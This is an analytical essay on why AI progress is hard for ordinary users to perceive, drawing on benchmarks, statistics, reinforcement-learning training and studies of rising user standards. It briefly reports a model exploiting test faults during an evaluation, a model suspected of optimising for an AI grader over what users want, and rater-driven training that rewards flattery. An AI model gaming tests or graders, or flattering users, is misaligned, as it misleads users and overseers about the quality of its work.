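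Some everyday answers are wrong for reasons that a more capable model can't fix. A chatbot that can't find current opening hours may give the wrong answer about which nearby pharmacy is open on Sunday evening, even after several generations of models. A running plan for someone with a bad knee may also stay wrong if the user never mentions what is wrong with the knee. Practical guidance is the largest topic, and good guidance depends on the user's circumstances. A chatbot that asked a sensible question or remembered last month's injury could be far more useful without being any better at mathematics.

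Cowen's two sectors don't cover everything. Some ordinary questions still get imperfect answers, and developers could improve some of these with more effort. Users also can't see some mistakes. Most people who ask whether two medicines are safe together don't know the answer, so they can't tell when a new model corrects an old one's mistake.

### The same progress on a short question and a long task

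METR's time-horizon formula can illustrate why the same progress looks small on short questions and large on long tasks. With logarithms to base 2, which count doublings, and β set at 0.5 per doubling, it becomes:

P(success) = σ(0.5 × log₂(h/t))

As before, h is the model's horizon, t the length of the task and σ the logistic function. Each doubling of the horizon adds 0.5 to the number inside σ. (In the version with natural logarithms, the same slope is a β of about 0.72.)

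Suppose the horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. METR's chart shows a slightly larger increase between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. For a one-minute question, h/t starts at 60. Half the base-2 logarithm of 60 is about 2.95, and σ(2.95) is about 0.95, so the chance of success is about 95%. When the horizon reaches 16 hours, h/t is 960, half its base-2 logarithm is about 4.95, and the chance of success is 99.3%.

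| Time a skilled person needs | Success at a 1-hour horizon | Success at a 16-hour horizon | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95.0% | 99.3% | 4.3 |
| 10 minutes | 78.5% | 96.4% | 18.0 |
| 1 hour | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 8 hours | 18.2% | 62.2% | 44.0 |

About one in 23 one-minute questions changes from failure to success, compared with closer to one in two eight-hour tasks. Someone who hands over whole days of work would see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, but someone who asks quick questions would see only a slight improvement in answers that were already nearly always right.

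This example is only an illustration, because METR's curve comes mostly from software tasks and fits the short ones poorly. Everyday questions also differ from software tasks in what makes them hard. Someone who doesn't know when the clocks go back can't work it out in an hour, even though the question takes only seconds for a person who knows. The result also depends on the slope, β. With the flatter slope implied by the Claude Opus 4.5 figures, about 0.4 per doubling, success on a one-minute question rises from 91% to 98%, and about one question in 15 changes. The general pattern still holds, because success can't rise above 100% and short questions start close to it.

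Although the gain is only 4.3 points, errors fall about sevenfold, from one question in 20 to one in 143. In June 2025 people sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day, and about half of them asked for information or advice. If the models failed on those requests at the same rates as on the one-minute questions in the example, the better model would prevent about 55 million failures a day, and hardly any of the users would know that they had been spared one.

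### How many questions it takes to notice

Suppose a user asks ten one-minute questions. The old model in the example has a 60% chance of answering all ten correctly, and the new model has a 93% chance. In most cases, then, the user sees no mistakes from either model.

Statisticians can calculate how many questions would make the difference reliably visible. They usually design a test so that it has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a given size (its power) and only a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. If each model gets its own set of questions, the approximate number needed for each is:

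n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. n is about 235 per model for the one-minute questions and about 16 for the eight-hour tasks.

Few people ask one model 235 suitable questions before the next comes out. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If half of those are questions, the average user needs more than four months to ask 235, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

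Putting the same questions to both models helps less than one might expect. Even if the new model never fails where the old one succeeded, the user must find at least six questions on which it does better before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With changes this rare, the user would have to ask about 185 questions to have an 80% chance of finding six.

The user must also judge every answer correctly. It is easy to check how many letters a word has, but much harder to check whether a rash needs a doctor, because people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't already know.

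Users may also get better at using chatbots. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude rated the longer-standing users' conversations as successful about 4 percentage points more often, comparing the same kinds of task and adjusting for the model, country and type of use. These users may have learned to ask better questions, or they may have been more skilled from the start. The difference is about as large as the one-minute gain in the example. A user whose answers improve by that much can't easily tell whether the model or their own questions got better.

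OpenAI can measure changes that no single user could see. Chatterji and colleagues tracked the ratio of good to bad reactions across about a million messages and found that it rose over time. They couldn't attribute all of the rise to better models, because the users and their questions changed too. But it suggests that answers were still improving when many users would have had little chance of noticing.

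### Blind comparisons and Elo ratings

A user could skip the scoring and simply compare two answers blind, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. The Elo formula gives the result to expect:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Δ is one model's lead in rating points, and the expected score is the share of comparisons that model should win, counting a draw as half a win. The formula is the same logistic curve as before, in different units. With a lead of 50 points, 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57, so the stronger model should win about 57% of comparisons.

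| Lead in Elo points | Expected share of wins | Blind comparisons needed (80% power, 5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 200 | 76.0% | about 27 |

Arena collects enough votes to tell closely ranked models apart, but a single user makes too few comparisons to do so. Someone who tries five blind comparisons between models 50 points apart has a 37% chance of preferring the weaker model in at least three, and could then reasonably conclude that the upgrade was worse.

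An Elo lead is also an average over many kinds of question, so it may not match the experience of someone who asks only some of them. Suppose two models do equally well on 80% of the questions people ask on Arena, so that votes on those split evenly. If the stronger model wins 86% of the votes on the other 20%, it wins 57% overall, which again corresponds to a 50-point lead. People who ask only questions from the 80% would see no difference however many comparisons they made, while people who ask only questions from the other 20% would need about 13 comparisons to see one.

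### Many small steps

Developers release models often, so regular users get the improvement gradually. Few people switch directly from a model with a one-hour horizon to one with a 16-hour horizon.

Suppose the four doublings in the example arrive in four releases. Success on one-minute questions then rises from 95.0% to 96.9%, 98.1%, 98.8% and 99.3%. A user would need about 1,700 questions per model to detect the first improvement and about 7,100 to detect the last. A user who tested each new version against the one before would probably find no difference all four times, even though the error rate had fallen sevenfold overall. Someone who stopped using chatbots after the first version and came back for the last would need only the original 235 questions per model to detect the difference.

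Similarly, five successive gains of 10 Elo points add up to a 50-point lead, but detecting each one takes about 9,500 comparisons.

If a company released one model a year instead of four, capability could grow just as much over the year, but users would be more likely to notice because the improvement would come in one larger step. Frequent releases may be one reason the past few years have felt uneventful to people who used chatbots throughout.

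Some changes don't come with a new model. Chatterji and colleagues mention that OpenAI occasionally updates both the model behind ChatGPT and its system prompt, the written instructions the model receives with every message. A user who doesn't know about an update has no obvious moment to compare answers from before and after it.

### Answers that get worse

A new model can get questions wrong that the old one got right, which the arithmetic so far has left out. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how often this happens, using a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error.

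Cacioli compared two pairs of small open models, Meta's Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each has 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. He gave them 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered every question ten times, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. He counted a question as changed only if the number of correct answers out of ten differed between the two models in a pair by more than chance would explain.

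Llama's overall accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, but its answers improved on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%. Cacioli calls the total share that changed, here 21%, churn. Qwen's accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, with better answers on 15.3% of the questions and worse answers on 12.7%, a churn of 28%.

The changes on individual questions were often large. Among questions where the results changed, the typical shift was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine for Qwen. Each new model also did worse in one subject, Llama 3.1 in physics and Qwen 3 in law. A law student who chose Qwen 3 for its higher overall score would therefore have got worse answers than before.

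Asking each version a question once is a poor way to find these changes. For the Llama pair, Cacioli also ran each model once per question, with the randomness turned off. This single run missed 42% of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise.

The study covers only two pairs of models, all far smaller than those behind the main chatbots, and exam questions that they got wrong more often than right. Churn would probably be much lower on everyday questions that both versions nearly always answer correctly. Even on the exam questions, most results did not change. Both Llama versions were always right or both were always wrong on 52% of the 2,000 questions, and the same was true of the Qwen pair on 67%.

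Some of the churn is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a check that shuffled the version labels showed that chance alone could produce as many deteriorations as Cacioli found for Qwen. The paper's figures for Llama don't quite agree with each other. It gives 426 changed questions (21%) in one place, but the improvements and deteriorations it lists elsewhere add up to 591 (30%). The result is precise enough to say only that roughly between a fifth and a third of the questions changed.

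Large models can get worse at particular tasks too. Cacioli cites work by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% that June. Few people ask a chatbot about prime numbers, so most users would not have noticed. But anyone who relied on GPT-4 for this would have been right to complain that it had got worse, regardless of its average score.

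## Where progress is concentrated, and who has access to it

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, wrote a post about why people disagree so sharply over how good AI has become. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his account of two groups. One tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembers the silly mistakes, while the other uses the newest models professionally for programming, mathematics or research, inside coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Karpathy thinks the two groups are talking past each other because each has seen something real.

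Karpathy gives two reasons people miss AI progress. The first is that many judge AI by old or free models, which a subscription would fix. The second is that even the best models have improved most in technical fields and much less in search, writing and advice, so someone who pays for the best model and asks it everyday questions would still miss most of the progress. He offers no measurements for either claim, but other people's measurements support parts of both.

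### How a model learns from tests

Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and gets a score, called a reward, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward is verifiable if a program can check the model's answer, for example by running its code to see if it passes tests.

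Imagine an exercise that asks for a short program to sort dates written in different formats. The developers have prepared twenty tests, each with a list of dates and the correct order. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A computer runs each attempt on the twenty tests. An attempt that passes all of them gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0.
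3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so those two are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below it.
4. The training program changes the model's parameters slightly, which makes the two successful attempts more likely and the other six less likely.
5. The model goes on to the next exercise, and nobody has to read any of the code.

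In a simple version of the method, the fourth step uses this formula:

new parameters = old parameters + η × average of [(r − r̄) × ∇ log p]

Here r is an attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and p is the probability that the model would write that attempt. The term ∇ log p is the change in the parameters that would make the attempt more likely, and η is a small number that keeps each change small. When an attempt does better than average, r − r̄ is positive and the attempt becomes more likely, while an attempt that does worse becomes less likely.

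The model can learn to sort dates without being shown how, as long as some of its attempts succeed. Training makes those attempts more likely, along with anything that helped them pass, such as checking for two-digit years or rereading the code before finishing.

Under this formula, a model learns nothing from an exercise if all eight attempts pass, because every reward equals the average, r − r̄ is zero, and the parameters stay the same. The same happens if all eight fail. So a model learns only from exercises it sometimes gets right, and developers have to keep finding harder ones. Even if a program could mark everyday questions, a chatbot would learn nothing more from the ones it always answers correctly.

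Tests can be wrong or incomplete. A model may exploit a fault in them, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, and code that passes may still be hard to maintain. But tests cost very little to run and give the same result every time, so developers can use them on a huge number of attempts.

### Why advice and prose are harder

Now suppose a user is moving abroad and asks whether to tell her sister before or after the sister's wedding. A model can write eight answers to this too, but no program can check them and return a 1 or a 0. It might take months to see how the advice turned out, the developer wouldn't hear about it, and the sister might have taken the news badly either way.

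Developers can ask people to rate the answers instead, but people are slow, cost money and often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people judged each of thousands of model-written replies in everyday dialogues, and all five gave the same score only about a quarter of the time. Raters can also favor flattering or confident answers, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to please people without giving better advice.

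Another option is to have a second model mark each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way and shows how much effort it takes. It has 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, such as how to get back into a locked account or whether an email is a scam. For each question, an expert with more than ten years' experience listed what a good answer should include and avoid, often starting from a model's draft, and a second expert checked the list. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the answers.

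Gemini and the experts both marked a sample of answers. Their marks correlated at 0.96 on facts and 0.78 on delivery, which includes tone and relevance (1 would be perfect agreement). So a program can score advice, but experts had to write and check criteria for every question. Gemini's marks were more reliable on facts, which readers often can't judge for themselves, than on tone and relevance, which they can.

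In summer 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would make reinforcement learning work in every field. By April 2026, according to The Decoder, nothing concrete had come of them.

A program can check some everyday work, such as the sums in a household budget, but it can't check some aspects of technical work, such as whether a large piece of software will be easy to change in two years. Karpathy's theory therefore predicts slow progress on some technical work and fast progress on any everyday task that developers find a way to check.

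### Who pays for better models

Karpathy's other explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), is that technical work is worth more in sales to businesses, so the largest part of the developers' teams works on improving how models do it.

The order in which OpenAI published its benchmarks fits this. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, September 2025) introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. OpenAI released LifeVal, its benchmark of everyday tasks, in November 2026.

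The delay was shorter than the publication dates suggest, though. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) quotes an OpenAI post saying that the company had already spent a year using LifeVal to "measure and improve" its models. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to care about everyday use. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* mentions growing competition from Meta, which launched its own agent in September. Karpathy's point about priorities was probably more accurate in April 2026 than it will be in 2027.

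### Has everyday advice improved?

Cowen thinks answers to everyday questions can't improve much because they are already nearly perfect. Karpathy thinks they could improve, but that developers have less incentive to work on them and no easy way to train for them. Scores on a careful test of everyday advice should barely change in either case, but they should be high if Cowen is right and mediocre if Karpathy is.

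HelpBench is one such test, though only for privacy, safety and security. Meiklejohn and colleagues reworded questions from Reddit posts and asked each one five times to 18 models from seven developers. The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 87%. Within most model families, scores changed by between −3 and +2 percentage points from one version to a later one of the same size. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen, which gained 16 points between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

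The models had plenty of room to improve. Across all of them, 14% of answers, or about one in seven, scored below 65%, though the researchers call this "one in ten". The share was about 7% for GPT-5 and about 36% for Qwen 3. On a few questions, every model averaged below 65%.

Some of the bad advice was dangerous. When asked how to hide a location from an abuser, one model suggested visiting a shop in disguise, because abusers supposedly seldom go there around midday. Other mistakes were harder to spot. When asked about copying a file into an encrypted vault and securely deleting it, models explained the vault correctly but did not warn that the original file would still be on the computer. A user who followed that advice would probably have been satisfied with it.

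Some changes are larger than the average scores indicate. The table shows how often each model met the criteria. Higher is better in the first and third columns, and lower is better in the other two.

| Model | Included the right facts | Made wrong or harmful claims | Delivered the answer well | Had faults in delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 8% | 75% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 7% | 82% | 14% |
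| GPT-5.3 | 82% | 7% | 92% | 13% |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 9% | 84% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 79% | 13% | 91% | 29% |
| Qwen 3 | 83% | 12% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 88% | 7% | 91% | 34% |

Most of Qwen's gain came from better delivery, though the facts in its answers also got better. xAI's Grok 4.20 delivered its answers better than Grok 4 but left out more of the right facts and made more false or harmful claims. Someone who can't check the facts might well think Grok had improved.

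HelpBench therefore supports Karpathy more than Cowen, at least on this kind of advice. But the versions in each family were probably released fairly close together, and the test didn't include GPT-6 or the other models released since the summer. The rubrics may also favour older models, because the experts wrote them while looking at answers from models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. A newer model would get no credit for a good point that nobody had thought of.

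### Conversation, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Subasic and colleagues at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tested ordinary conversation rather than advice. They hired professional scriptwriters on Upwork to write dialogues about things like choosing a car, fixing a printer or following a recipe, then had various models write the next line at each point in a dialogue. Raters saw the model's line beside the scriptwriter's, without knowing which was which. They scored how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's line was a reasonable way to continue.

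GPT-3.5 scored higher than the later GPT-4o. Surprised, the researchers looked more closely at 60 replies on which the two models' scores differed and found that GPT-4o tended to be wordier and less engaging. Sixty replies are too few to settle the cause. The researchers also overstate the result when they say that people tended to prefer GPT-3.5, because the raters never compared the two models directly. The raters were also told to mark down wordier replies on content, so the scoring rules may explain part of GPT-4o's lower score.

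GPT-5 scored well above both older models, so conversation did improve between GPT-4o and GPT-5, at least by this measure. When the researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on some of their dialogues, its scores for content and style rose by about 40%, to about the same level as GPT-5's. The trained model had an advantage because it had learned from the same group of scriptwriters whose lines the raters used for comparison. Even so, the result shows that developers can improve a model's everyday conversation without a verifiable reward by training it on suitable examples.

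Reasonableness scores hardly differed between models, and every model, including GPT-3.5, scored well above 80%. Someone who judged replies only by whether they were sensible would therefore have seen little change between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.

### Errands improved faster than answers

The best evidence against Karpathy comes from LifeVal. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 49.3% on LifeVal's everyday tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80% nine months later. That 31-point rise is nearly twice the largest change in any model family's overall HelpBench score, which was Qwen's 16-point gain.

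OpenAI began with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people what they would most like an assistant to help with. About a hundred users wrote the tasks and rubrics, and they had to show that they knew what a good result looked like. For example, anyone proposing a financial planning task needed to have worked with a financial adviser for several years. HeadTopics reports that Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent recently diagnosed with diabetes. Neither score comes with an earlier one for comparison, so the diabetes task doesn't show how much health advice has improved.

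These tasks are very different from the questions in HelpBench. According to *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the model has to choose between kindergartens based on location, cost, the journey and the family's needs, rather than just list some. It may have to browse websites or use details from earlier chats. The same abilities help a coding agent gather information and keep track of many requirements over a long task, so the big gain on LifeVal may come partly from progress that developers first made for technical work.

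The 31-point gain may also come from training for the test. OpenAI had used LifeVal to improve its models for a year before it published the scores. IT之家 notes that outsiders can't check the results because they don't have the full set of tasks, the scoring code or a margin of error. I would not treat the 31 points as exact, but a gain of that size is hard to explain by noise alone.

### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

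OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists, recommends Sol for everyday work, and claims that Astra's documents read less like AI. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide for developers describes Astra as more concise and direct than earlier models.

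Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected early users' reactions to Astra and found that most were negative. He thinks Astra is very intelligent but has "very low wisdom", meaning it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also suspects that it is good at producing what an AI grader would score highly, whether or not the user wanted that. If he is right, this is a drawback of training models on work that only another model can grade.

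The staff of Every, a company of about 30 people, tried Astra on their own work. They called it a real step back for writing and found it stopped too soon when building whole programs. People with hard technical problems were happier. One user said Astra had finished a mathematics project that he or she had already spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Opinions on its writing varied, and one programmer thought it wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models.

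These opinions came from enthusiasts in the first days after a release, so they are weak evidence of what the average user thinks. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

OpenAI had faced similar complaints in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI just made GPT-5 friendlier, but will that stop user complaints?*, many people missed GPT-4o's friendly manner, and one wrote that they had lost their only friend overnight. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Subasic and colleagues scored GPT-5 higher than GPT-4o at conversation.

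### What free and paying users get

Karpathy's point about access depends on how much free and paid versions differ. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers have access to the two new models, and doesn't mention free accounts. Plus costs $20 a month in the United States. Benedict Evans writes in *How will OpenAI compete?* that only 5% of ChatGPT users pay.

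Paying doesn't give unlimited use of the best model. One of the users Mowshowitz quotes loved Astra but used up the allowance on a $20 plan so quickly that he kept Claude Opus 5.5 for routine coding. Cost is an obvious reason for limits. OpenAI charges developers $40 per million tokens of Astra's output, four times as much as for Sol's. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

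Two people with the same model can also get different results, because many models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. On a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting but ties with its rivals one step lower. The software around a model can affect results too. Astra scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

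ChatGPT's voice mode was the clearest case of an old model in a current product. In April 2026 Willison pointed out that it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which suggested a model from the time of GPT-4o. Anyone who judged AI progress by talking to ChatGPT that spring was judging a model about two years old. Willison thought many people didn't realise this, because they expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to.

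### The capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The company estimated this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it reasons. It assumes that harder questions make a model reason for longer, so a higher count should mean more ambitious use.

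OpenAI compared a "typical user" of its paid Plus plan, at the median, with a "power user" at the 95th percentile. The power user used seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message. If the same people lead on both measures, they also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user.

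Everyone in the comparison had the same plan, so the sevenfold gap comes from how people use the product, not from differences in access. OpenAI found something similar in companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. Among employees who used it at least monthly, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 19% had never used data analysis.

Reasoning tokens measure a model's effort, though, not the benefit to the user. Someone who asks whether cooked rice is safe to freeze may get all the help they need from a few tokens, while a model may spend thousands on a puzzle and still get it wrong. Better models can also produce better work with fewer tokens. On GDPval v2, OpenAI's newer test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with 22% fewer output tokens. By January's measure, people who switched to a more efficient model could seem to be using AI less fully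 while getting better work from it.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Heavy users of almost anything use several times as much as the median user. If a few library members borrow seven times as many books as most, that doesn't mean the others read too little. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. It also has a commercial interest in the gap, because the same document promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, as a way to close it.

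Evans, a technology analyst, thinks people talk of a "capability gap" to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning it doesn't meet a strong need for most people who try it. He notes that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day on average. If people can't think of anything to ask on an average day, he argues, a better model may not help. They may not know where to start, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

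Evans goes too far when he concludes that these people use ChatGPT only a couple of times a week at most. A person could send two messages every day and stay well under 1,000 a year. Infrequent use also doesn't prove that a product has little value, since someone might use a chatbot rarely but for important things, such as understanding a diagnosis. But his main objection still holds, because OpenAI's figures don't show whether typical users are missing out or simply have few difficult questions.

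### What better access would change

A better subscription plan would probably help little with short typed questions. On HelpBench, Meiklejohn and colleagues found almost no difference between larger and smaller models from the same developers. Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 scored within one point of each other, and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. People using a much weaker model would gain more from upgrading, since Qwen 3 gave poor answers about five times as often as GPT-5.

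At least in April 2026, people who talked to a chatbot had more to gain than people who typed, because switching voice mode to a current model would have given them about two years of progress in one noticeable step.

The difference could be largest for long errands. If LifeVal is even roughly right, a parent who gave a kindergarten search to GPT-5.2 last winter and to GPT-6 Astra this autumn would probably have got a much more useful result the second time. But the parent would need a suitable subscription, know that the model can do such a job, and be willing to give it the family's budget and address. Karpathy passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw, an agent that became popular early in 2026, drew so much attention because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents. If so, ordinary users do notice progress when a product lets them experience it.

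Access may become less of an obstacle as prices fall. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol beats GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost, less than three months after Astra's release. Evans expects advertising to help OpenAI pay to give free users its newest models. But many of those users would still ask the same short questions and get much the same answers.

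## How users' standards rise as models improve

A chatbot's answers can improve without making its users happier, because people expect more as they get used to good answers. A reply that impressed someone in 2023 may seem barely adequate today. These rising expectations could hide progress, and could also make an unchanged chatbot seem to be getting worse.

### Judging against past experience

The American psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge things against an adaptation level, a reference formed from their past experience of similar things. This level keeps moving towards recent experience, so a suitcase feels light to someone who has spent the morning carrying sacks of cement.

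In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea to happiness. People enjoy a pay rise, then get used to the money and end up about as satisfied as before, so they must keep gaining just to stay where they are. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. Later psychologists revised the theory, but its basic mechanism is easy to apply to chatbots.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Helson's own, shows how the reference might move:

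new level = old level + k × (quality of the latest answer − old level)

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the user adapts. Suppose k is 0.02 and a user who expects answers that score 60 out of 100 starts getting answers that score 70. The first answer raises the user's expectation by 0.2 points. After a hundred such answers, the expectation is nearly 69, and a score of 70 no longer pleasantly surprises the user.

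If answers instead improve by a steady amount g each time, the gap between the answers and the user's level settles at g/k. With g at 0.1, the gap is 5 points whether the answers are worth 70 or 90, so the user would be equally pleased with either. If the model then stopped improving, the gap would shrink towards zero, and the user would feel let down even though the answers were as good as ever.

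### A threshold for acceptable answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for a rising standard in votes from Chatbot Arena. Besides choosing one of the two anonymous answers, voters there can call a tie or say that both are bad. In the researchers' model of a vote, the two answers have perceived qualities qₐ and q_b, and the voter has a threshold r. The voter rejects both answers when:

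max(qₐ, q_b) < r

A voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below their threshold, r. Suppose r is 60 and the answers are worth 50 and 58. The voter rejects both. A year later, better models write answers worth 65 and 72. If the voter's threshold is still 60, they pick the second answer, but if it has risen to 75, they reject both again. In that case, anyone counting rejections would see no progress, although the better answer had improved by 14 points.

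A voter can decide which of two answers is better without using a threshold. A rising r should therefore produce more rejections but leave preferences mostly unchanged. This is only approximately true, because a higher r also changes which pairs of answers still get a preference.

### Over a million votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu used only votes on models that stayed the same, so that they could separate changes in voters from changes in models. Some were dated versions that developers had promised not to alter, and others were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro", which can refer to different models over time. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 106 models from May 2023 to August 2024.

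They then estimated how verdicts on each pair of models changed:

chance of rejection = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair's baseline accounts for how good its two models are, so β reflects only changes in how people judged the same two models. The estimate was 1.71 percentage points a month (95% interval about 1.4 to 2.1). On average, voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time.

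Most pairs were on the site only briefly, and 92% of the votes date from 2024, so the trend over the whole period depends on linking many overlapping pairs. But fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and rejections rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. If the quality of the better answer follows a bell curve, a modest rise in users' threshold, of about 0.3 standard deviations, would be enough to increase rejections by half.

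Preferences were much steadier. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend from January to August. The margin of error allows a change of up to 1.9 points either way, while rejections rose by about 14 points. If voters had simply become careless, the stronger model's share should have moved towards 50%. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?*, a Polish newspaper report on the study, wrongly says that voters stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

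The 2023 data are less consistent. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when few people voted and the site had few models, then partly recovered.

### Returning voters and newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product can fall just because different people are rating it. Early buyers often like a product more than later ones do. If a change in voters were the whole explanation on Arena, each voter's own judgments would stay about the same.

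Among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, the rejection rate for the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Comparing the same identifier's votes on the same pair more than a month apart showed a rise of 2.30 points a month, though from only 11,642 votes. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to reject a given pair for each month later they arrived. These newcomers may have learned to expect more by using ChatGPT or other chatbots elsewhere.

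The identifiers come from network addresses, so they don't correspond exactly to people. A household may share an address, and someone who votes at home and later at work may count as two newcomers.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also checked whether voters became harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. They found no such effect, and if anything, votes from the same identifier were slightly milder. This fits slow adaptation, in which a single answer barely changes a voter's standard, but it would also fit standards that didn't depend on the models people saw on Arena.

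### How much progress the rising standard hid

Models on Arena improved a lot between May 2023 and August 2024. By the Elo formula, an average model from the end of this period would score about 78% against an average one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all comparisons in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023.

The results for unchanged pairs suggest how this could happen. By August 2024, voters were 17.8 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair than in May 2023. Subtracting this from 20.6% suggests voters with the old standard would have rejected only about 3% of the new models' pairs. This estimate is very rough, because the 17.8 points have a wide margin of error and the subtraction assumes the change was the same for all pairs.

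Comparing the first and last months also makes progress look more hidden than it was. The August data cover only two weeks, and both traffic and rejections jumped on August 7. August had the highest rejection rate of any month, and the lowest monthly rate was 13.8%. The average over the whole period was 17.0%, below the May 2023 level. Rising standards probably hid much, but not all, of the improvement.

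### Harder questions and other explanations

Voters might have become harsher because they asked harder questions, because developers ran the same models differently, or because Arena changed its website. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested these explanations by repeating the analysis on smaller sets of votes.

| Votes included | Monthly rise in rejections | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 points | 17.1% |
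| Easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 points | 14.7% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 points | 13.0% |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 points | 23.2% |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 points | 11.9% |

The rise varies between rows, but it is always roughly a tenth of the average rejection rate.

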